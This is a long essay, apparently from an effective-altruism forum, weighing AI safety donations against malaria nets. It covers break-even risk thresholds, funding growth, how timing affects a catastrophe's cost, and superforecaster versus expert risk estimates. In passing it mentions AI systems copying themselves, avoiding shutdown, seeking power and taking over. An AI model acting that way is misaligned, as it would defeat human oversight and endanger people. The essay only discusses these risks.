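The formula also helps to settle a disagreement between Alexander and Lifland. Alexander claimed that $30 million would cut the risk by much more than one in a million, which is roughly the cut needed to match GiveWell's charities. Lifland found this far from obvious. On Lifland's own inputs, $30 million cuts a 10% risk by ten in a million, but it cuts a 1% risk by exactly one in a million, which only just meets that requirement. Alexander's confidence was therefore reasonable for someone who thought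 the risk was high, but not for someone who put it at 1%.

If a catastrophe would kill half of humanity instead of everyone, the break-even probability against the Congo grant doubles to 1.8%. If it would kill everyone but the extra $100 million a year is needed for only ten years, the total cost falls to $1 billion and the break-even probability to 0.3%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about r, the share of the risk that the money removes.

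### Do returns fall as spending grows?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Lifland that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective. But he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, and perhaps hundreds. He guessed that a dollar added to that total would achieve a tenth to a hundredth as much as a dollar in the first billion. Someone who cared only about the near term could then easily prefer to fund mosquito nets. Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably required valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

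Lifland found it plausible but not obvious that later money for AI safety would achieve less than early money. Researchers had not yet agreed on how to approach the problem, so there was no set of easy projects to finish first. He was also unsure whether past efforts, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. If early money achieved little, later money would not necessarily achieve less.

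Spending has grown quickly since that exchange. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

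Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists expected grants for the main philanthropic funders, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The expected grants total about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The total excludes AI companies' and governments' own spending.

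Philanthropic spending in 2026 is about 18 times the $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley gave as a ceiling for earlier spending. Todd's best guess was that returns are logarithmic. If so, the next dollar is worth one eighteenth as much when the budget is 18 times as large. That factor of 18 is within Todd's range of 10 to 100.

If 80,000 Hours was right about the effect of raising annual spending from $100 million to $200 million, and returns have been logarithmic since then, removing another 1% of the risk would now take an extra $1.8 billion a year, or $54 billion over Lifland's 30 years. At a risk of 10%, saving the life of someone alive today would cost $6,750 instead of $375. AI safety would break even with the Congo grant at a risk of about 16%, and with a marginal grant at about 6%.

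The next table shows the break-even for a wider range of costs.

| Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Break-even at $4,100 per life | Break-even at $11,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million, for an unusually good project | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| $3 billion, as Lifland assumed | 0.91% | 0.34% |
| $30 billion, if returns are 10 times lower | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| $300 billion, if returns are 100 times lower | 91% | 34% |

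The first row matters because a donor doesn't have to fund an average project. Lifland thought the clearest opportunities in AI safety were much better than the last project to get funding. A donor who can find such projects, and who knows that nobody else would fund them, could still do more good than by giving to global health at a risk of 0.1%. Most donors would find it hard to identify these projects or to know whether someone else would fund them.

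In some ways, a shortage of people rather than money now limits the field. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra donation may only replace money that a larger funder would have given later. A talented person who joins the field may add much more than a donor.

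But Coefficient Giving also says that it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, and that it still turns down good proposals. Several organisations plan to grow quickly, including the research group Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. This suggests that the field can use more money than it could in 2022, so returns may have fallen by less than a factor of 18, though it doesn't show how much risk the money removes.

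Returns are falling in global health too. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness from 8 to 6 times the benchmark, and Coefficient Giving raised the amount it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100. But those changes at most double the cost of saving one more life, while the logarithmic curve implies that the cost in AI safety has risen 18-fold.

### How much risk does the money remove?

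Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general. The range came from Linch Zhang's proposal for a fund that would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. One reader objected that this was a proposed standard for deciding what to fund, not an estimate of what any project had achieved. A charity evaluator could likewise promise to fund anything that saves a life for $500, even if no such project existed.

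Zhang replied that projects chosen for their effect on the long future might still be the cheapest way to save present lives. But he said that much of his judgment had come from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, while GiveWell had spent years on its analyses. He added that some of the projects he favoured would help civilization recover after a disaster but would not save most of the people alive when it struck. The reader's objection seems right. The range belongs in a discussion of what funders are willing to pay and shouldn't count as separate support for the $375 estimate.

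Later work has not filled the gap. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) estimates the value of a career in AI safety by assuming that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the risk. The number came from a commenter on an earlier post, who had suggested 5–10%, and Hazem wrote that nobody had measured it. Hazem has since acknowledged errors in other parts of the calculation. If doubling the budget removed 5% of the risk instead of 1%, today's break-even probability against the Congo grant would drop from 16% to about 3%. An older model of AI safety spending gave a 750-fold range, from $16 to $12,000 per present life.

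Some AI safety work may increase the risk. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, argued that the hard part is making sure that one's effect is positive. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A third cited the default settings for a small alignment project in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. Under those settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference, and any difference it does make has a 30% chance of being harmful. If harms and benefits were equally large, the harms would cancel 43% of the expected benefit, and the cost per life saved would rise by three-quarters.

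A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that many people in the field accuse one another of increasing the danger from AI. The commenter feared that a government suddenly spending $100 billion a year might be worse than it spending nothing.

A donor can allow for some of this doubt by discounting the estimate. Suppose the $375 estimate has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise the money achieves nothing. The expected cost is then $3,750 per life, slightly less than the $4,100 for the Congo grant. If the chance is below about one in eleven, the nets are the better choice, even when the risk of catastrophe is 10%. This is a reasonable way to treat an estimate that rests on a guess, though the donor must also guess how likely the estimate is to be right.

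Better estimates may already exist in private. One reply to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* pointed out that the largest funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing would expose them to criticism. Donors outside those organisations therefore cannot check whether the marginal grant is closer to the first or last row of the table above.

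Rethink Priorities (2026) more systematically compares funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including one run by GiveWell and one for AI safety run by Longview Philanthropy. For each fund, it estimates how much good an extra dollar does now and how quickly this declines as the fund receives more money. It divides the benefits among six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and applies eight attitudes to risk. Someone close to the present-person view can use the model to give weight only to the early periods and see which funds still do well.

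The model makes each assumption visible, which is an improvement on a single number for each cause. But where data are missing, the researchers rely on existing research and expert judgment, and they have no trial or historical record from which to estimate how much AI risk a grant removes. Rethink Priorities is highly sceptical of putting all resources into one cause, because that would require too much confidence in such judgments.

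Alexander thought calculations like Lifland's settled very little. In his view, most people who hear that they and everyone they love may die will not compare the cost per life with that of helping chickens. But a perfectly consistent philosopher would have to face a dozen awkward questions before considering the long future, such as whether extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming. Alexander also asked whether donors should act on the ranking by putting everything into AI until the best projects ran out, and whether that had already happened.

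Lifland replied that he mainly cared about being honest with people who might devote their careers to the problem. If the case depends partly on future generations, those people should know. This is a good reply to Alexander's first point, because someone choosing a career or a charity does have to compare options, even if most people never do. Alexander's last question is harder to answer because it is Todd's question about the next dollar, which a table of averages can't resolve.

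### The same programme for a government and a donor

Lifland's $3 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk that everyone dies. If the United States values a life at $10 million and counts only its own 330 million people, the programme breaks even for the government, before any discounting, when that risk is about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. For a donor who could instead fund grants like the one in the Congo, it breaks even at 0.91%, or 1 in 110.

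The donor's threshold is 100 times as high as the government's. The government values each life at about 2,400 times what the donor would have to pay to save one, but it counts only one in 24 of the people the programme protects. If it counted everyone in the world at the same value, its threshold would fall to 1 in 270,000.

At a risk of 0.1%, which is between the two thresholds, the programme would save 3,300 American lives in expectation. The government would value those lives at $33 billion, 11 times the programme's $3 billion cost. Worldwide, it would save 80,000 people alive today in expectation. The same money would save about 730,000 lives at the Congo grant's cost per life, or 270,000 at the cost per life of a marginal grant.

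## Why does it matter how soon the catastrophe would come?

The donor's break-even is calculated as if the catastrophe would strike tomorrow, with all 8 billion people still alive. But many forecasts give a risk "by 2100", and on the present-person view, removing that risk is worth much less than removing an equal risk of catastrophe this decade. Many people alive today will have died of something else before a late catastrophe, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. Governments also discount later benefits, which lowers the value further.

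### How quickly the loss shrinks

The table uses a simplified population with roughly the world's present age structure. Life expectancy at birth is 73 years, and death rates at each age stay constant. The last four columns show how many years of life the average person alive today would lose if a catastrophe killed everyone at that time. People who die before then count as losing nothing.

| Age today | Share of population | Now | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 70 years |
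|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 32% | 66.4 | 56.5 | 36.9 | 4.8 |
| 20–39 | 30% | 47.6 | 37.7 | 19.0 | 0.2 |
| 40–59 | 23% | 29.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 60 and over | 15% | 14.3 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 44.5 | 34.9 | 18.7 | 1.6 |
| Share of today's total | | 100% | 78% | 42% | 4% |

In 30 years, about 70% of today's population would still be alive, with an average of 27 years left to live instead of 44.5. Today's population would therefore lose 42% as many years of life in a catastrophe then as in one now. In 70 years, only 16% would still be alive, nearly all of them now under 20, and they would have about 10 years left. Longer lifespans would slow this decline, and a breakthrough against ageing could slow it a great deal.

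Discounting makes the decline much steeper. At 3% a year, the lower of the two rates that Shulman and Thornley use, the 78%, 42% and 4% become 58%, 17% and less than 0.5%. At 7%, a catastrophe in 30 years counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Some governments value every death equally, whatever the person's age. They would ignore the fact that people alive today would have fewer years left by then, but at 7% they would still count the catastrophe in 30 years at only 9% of an immediate one. A donor who thinks a death in 2056 is as bad as a death today has no reason to discount and can use the table as it stands.

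The date of extinction makes almost no difference to a longtermist who accepts the figure of 100 trillion expected future people. That figure assumes 10 billion births a century, so if extinction comes in 70 years instead of 10, about 6 billion more people are born first, which is 0.006% of the total.

### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction, giving no weight to people who might never be born. Lewis assumed a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis also assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that spending $1 billion in any year would remove 1% of that year's risk.

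With those inputs, $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. Lewis entered some of them as ranges, which raised the expected benefit to about 330,000 years of life. The cost per year of life ran from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

The $9,200 figure is probably too high for a donor who wants to save as many years as possible. It is an average of costs, so the cases in which the money achieves little raise it sharply. Dividing $1 billion by the expected 330,000 years gives about $3,000 per year saved. Lewis's figure of 32.5 years is low, because people who have already reached 38 will on average live past 70.5. Using the table's 44.5 years instead would cut the cost by about another quarter.

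Even $3,000 is 30 times the $100 that Coefficient Giving will pay for a year of healthy life. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk compares well with extra health spending in rich countries but is unlikely to be the best option on a person-affecting view. He added that we should be suspicious if it were. As he intended, his estimate corrects the belief that this work is worthless unless one values possible future people.

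Lewis's inputs are much less favourable than those in Lifland's calculation for AI. Lifland's risk is ten times as high, and removing 1% of it costs $3 billion, compared with $100 billion over the century Lewis considers. One reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also pointed out that work against extinction would prevent smaller disasters too, which could make that work up to ten times more valuable.

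In the model, saving a year of life costs less if the same total risk falls within a shorter period. Suppose the whole 1% risk fell in the next ten years instead of being spread over a hundred. The risk in each of those years would be 0.1%, so $1 billion would remove ten times as much risk, and saving a year of life would cost about $300 instead of $3,000. If the risk over the decade were 3%, the cost would fall to about $100, which matches Coefficient Giving's limit.

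Waiting has the opposite effect. A commenter calculated that if the same money were spent ten years later, the average member of today's population would be 48, and the mean cost would rise from $9,200 to about $12,000. The table gives nearly the same result.

The estimate also assumes that the $1 billion reduces the risk for only one year, but research can go on reducing it for decades. If a single payment lowered the risk in every year of the century, it would do 100 times as much good if we also count the people alive in those later years, and the table implies about 29 times as much if we count only people alive today.

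### Which people count?

A bomb with a thousand-year timer would kill nobody alive today, so on the present-person view it does no harm. Most people don't accept that conclusion, including many who see no value in creating extra happy lives. They can avoid it by counting harm to everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes.

That change removes most of the decline. A catastrophe in 70 years that killed 10 billion people with an average of 40 years left would destroy 400 billion years of life, more than the 356 billion that today's population has left. On the present-person view, only about 13 billion of those years count. Lewis expected the world's population to get older, which would lower the value of preventing a later catastrophe somewhat but not dramatically.

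Some philosophers instead count everyone who will exist whatever we do. If the catastrophe would come in 2096, they count the death of a person born in 2060, who will exist whether or not we prevent it. They don't count the lost life of a person born in 2110, who will exist only if we prevent it. In this case, the total is the same as if we counted everyone alive in 2096.

But this view has trouble with identity. Which child a couple conceives depends on exact timing, and a large safety programme would change that timing for more and more people. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that nearly everyone born later would therefore be someone who would not have been born without the programme. Only people alive now would then exist whatever we do, so the view would become the same as the present-person view.

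Another commenter suggested that the view would have to compare population sizes, or treat the people in one future as counterparts of those in the other. Lewis agreed that this would be hard to do. He thought most people with person-affecting sympathies would still rather solve the puzzle than accept that a long enough delay makes a destructive act harmless. He also noted that people in every period do better if they all protect later generations than if each group protects only itself.

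Another variant, the time-relative interest account, makes the decline steeper. It holds that death is worse for someone with strong psychological ties to the future self who would have lived. Those ties weaken over time, so later years count for less. Lewis wrote that he would be surprised if this made a huge difference, because he thought most people see themselves as much the same person from about age 15. A commenter then guessed that it works like a discount of about 2% a year. The account also weakens the case for mosquito nets, because it lowers the value of saving very young children.

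### Where forecasts of timing stand

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

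The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Some more recent forecasts give much shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top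 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but several simple extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

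*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

The panel answered before METR's report appeared, so its dates may already be outdated. They may also have been too late even when the panel gave them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

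All of these dates are for capabilities. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until an AI system can do something, the time until AI visibly takes over, and the time until everyone is dead. The present-person view depends mainly on when people would die, which could be years after the technology arrives, or never. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts estimate a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, so 85% of the risk through 2050 falls after 2030.

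Still, if we assume that a catastrophe would come soon after the technology, we can combine the dates with the population table. A catastrophe in 2028 would destroy about 96% of the years of life that people alive today have left, and one in 2031 would destroy about 89%, so a shift of three years makes little difference to the loss. The share is about 52% in 2050, the experts' median date, and 29% in 2065. Moving the catastrophe from 2050 to 2028 would almost double the loss, whereas estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

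### Early and late risks for the same donor

The mosquito nets in the Congo grant cost $4,100 per life saved, or about $68 per year of life if each person saved is a child who gains 60 years. The table shows how high the total risk must be for Lifland's $3 billion AI programme to match that cost per year of life, without discounting.

| When the risk falls | Average share of present people's life-years at stake | Break-even total risk |
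|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the next ten years | 89% | 1.4% |
| Evenly from now to 2100 | 39% | 3.2% |
| Evenly from 2050 to 2100 | 21% | 5.9% |

These figures are higher than the earlier break-even of 0.91%, partly because the average person has fewer years left than a child saved from malaria. At a total risk of 2%, the donor should fund AI safety if the danger comes within the next ten years, but choose the nets if it comes after 2050. For a longtermist who counts the 100 trillion future people, the threshold is far lower and almost the same in every row. Shorter timelines therefore bring the two views' thresholds closer together, even if the total risk doesn't change.

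The difference is larger for a government that discounts future benefits at 3% a year. For that government, removing a risk spread over the next ten years is worth about eleven times as much as removing an equal risk spread over 2050 to 2100.

Short timelines may also leave less time for useful work. New researchers take years to train, and a project that finishes in 2030 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2028. In the undiscounted table, removing a risk in the next ten years is worth about four times as much as removing one after 2050. That advantage disappears if the same money would remove less than a quarter as large a share of the early risk as of the later one.

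Someone who takes the present-person view in 2050 will count everyone alive then, so they may want to spend heavily on a late risk that a donor with the same view largely ignores today. Starting then may be soon enough for projects that take only a few years. But research or institutions that take decades to build would have to start earlier, when the present-person view gives much less reason to pay for them.

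## What do superforecasters estimate, and how far should they be trusted?

For a donor who counts only people alive today, the break-even risk for AI safety ranges from below 0.1% for an unusually good project to more than 10% if returns have fallen sharply. Published estimates of the risk cover the same range, so the donor's choice may depend on which estimate they believe. Some of the lowest estimates come from superforecasters, generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

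### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Hadshar gives the medians for the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts who answered the AI questions.

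| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's forecasts, 92% of the extinction risk and two-thirds of the catastrophe risk up to 2100 fall after 2050, when risks count for much less on the present-person view.

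Catastrophes that fall short of extinction may be the larger part of the danger to people alive today. At the current population, a 0.38% risk of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. A 1.75% risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, but not everyone, adds at least 14 million expected deaths, or 70 million if the catastrophe kills half.

The teams' arguments help explain why the superforecasters' catastrophe figure is more than five times their extinction figure. Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach the millions of people in remote places. Both points apply much less to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Participants who gave higher estimates argued that AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might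 improve itself until it found a way.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts and scored better the closer they came. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave a median extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100, and the five best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%. This would favour the lower numbers if skill at predicting other people carried over to predicting AI. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together a lot.

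### What the two sides disagree about

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who already disagreed strongly, 11 of them sceptical and 11 concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism had recommended.

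The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that on most continents, many large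 mammals died out when humans arrived.

The two groups' estimates are much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. A longtermist can therefore see the groups as largely agreeing about the size of the problem. But a disaster in 2450 would harm nobody alive today, so on the present-person view the groups still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

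Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

One reader of the results suggested that the concerned side needs long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with the past. Another agreed but still found the arguments unconvincing, saying that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and that this one had failed to persuade people who were chosen for their predictive record and had little to lose by changing their minds.

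Another group of superforecasters examined one such argument premise by premise. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, which Carlsmith compares with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

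| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building sufficiently advanced AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
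| The result is permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their final figure is lower than his because they gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected developers to build advanced AI and have trouble aligning it, but they also expected people to contain the damage.

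Carlsmith points out that the last premise is partly an ethical question. Someone concerned with people alive today can stop at the fifth premise, where the superforecasters' medians give a 0.5% chance of disempowerment.

The same group's answers depended heavily on how Good Judgment worded the question. The superforecasters gave a 1% probability when asked directly whether all six premises were true, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Multiplying may give too low a number if people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate each later one. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, though over a much longer period.

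### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' overall forecasts and the forecasts the institute collected from four leading AI models in September.

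| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel figures in the table are medians for experts, not superforecasters. The summary does compare the two groups on a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster expected serious harm of this kind, giving it a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts' 62%.

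The experts' overall estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half the estimate AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has since advanced much faster than either group expected. The panel includes a broader range of experts, which probably explains much of the difference.

The two scenarios can't easily be combined into a single risk. The institute had asked panellists to predict how others on the panel would later describe the state of AI, but it reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. After critics objected, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030 (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

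The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress may also have causes other than speed. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a forecast of what will happen if a condition holds can reflect the condition's causes as well as its effects. For example, weak regulation might make rapid progress more likely and could also raise the risk by itself. This matters little for estimating the risk once progress has turned out to be rapid, but much more for deciding whether to slow AI down.

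AI models now forecast well enough that their estimates deserve some attention. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is mostly ordinary short-range questions. But for catastrophe by 2050, the estimates from the four models in the table ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers many more models, 241 from 33 developers. Researchers gave each one a question from a survey of AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The estimates vary far less than those of human experts, but developers train these models on much of the same text, so the result is closer to a summary of what people have written than to 241 separate judgments.

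### Who gives the highest estimates?

In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, 13 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between extinction and disempowerment, which many people could survive. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Applying that chance to the whole 25% risk estimate gives an extinction risk of about 6%, which is still 16 times 0.38%.

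Selection probably explains much of the rest. People rarely build a career around preventing a disaster they consider almost impossible. One commenter also objected that the organisers had chosen whom to invite partly by who already shared a particular set of ideas.

Selection can strongly skew estimates of AI risk. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Slight differences in wording and considerable advances in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, also warns that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

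The tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%, and one reader suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so differences in general outlook may explain some of the disagreement about AI.

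Some of the worried experts entered the field because they found the arguments for AI risk convincing, so a survey of safety leaders would produce a high estimate whether the true risk was 1% or 30%. Its result is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, though none of this shows that the experts are wrong.

Another reader pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in recent competitions and estimated a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

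### How accurate have superforecasters been about AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, and that both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to pay attention to group medians.

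The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given to four outcomes: the scores language models achieved on three tests, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

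In clean energy, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and faster growth in carbon capture than occurred, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change made their forecasts more accurate on these questions but less accurate on AI.

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd notes that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Alexander mentions this forecast as one of many such failures.

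Forecasters did better on the wider effects of AI. Most thought it would not have changed GDP or employment much by now, and Todd says they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. Accuracy scores therefore give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the AI experts' 3%, or the reverse. Extinction forecasts can't be judged by their own track record either, because nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction.

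### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

It is tempting to conclude that people who were wrong about AI's abilities must also be wrong about the risk. But if only powerful AI could cause extinction, the risk has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction if there is powerful AI).

The scored questions about AI test only the first part, whether powerful AI will be developed. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave that a 90% chance, so raising it to 100% would change their overall estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. If the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises had been certain that advanced AI would be possible by 2070, the product of their medians would have risen only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their estimates are low because they doubt that powerful AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, which the scored questions don't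 test.

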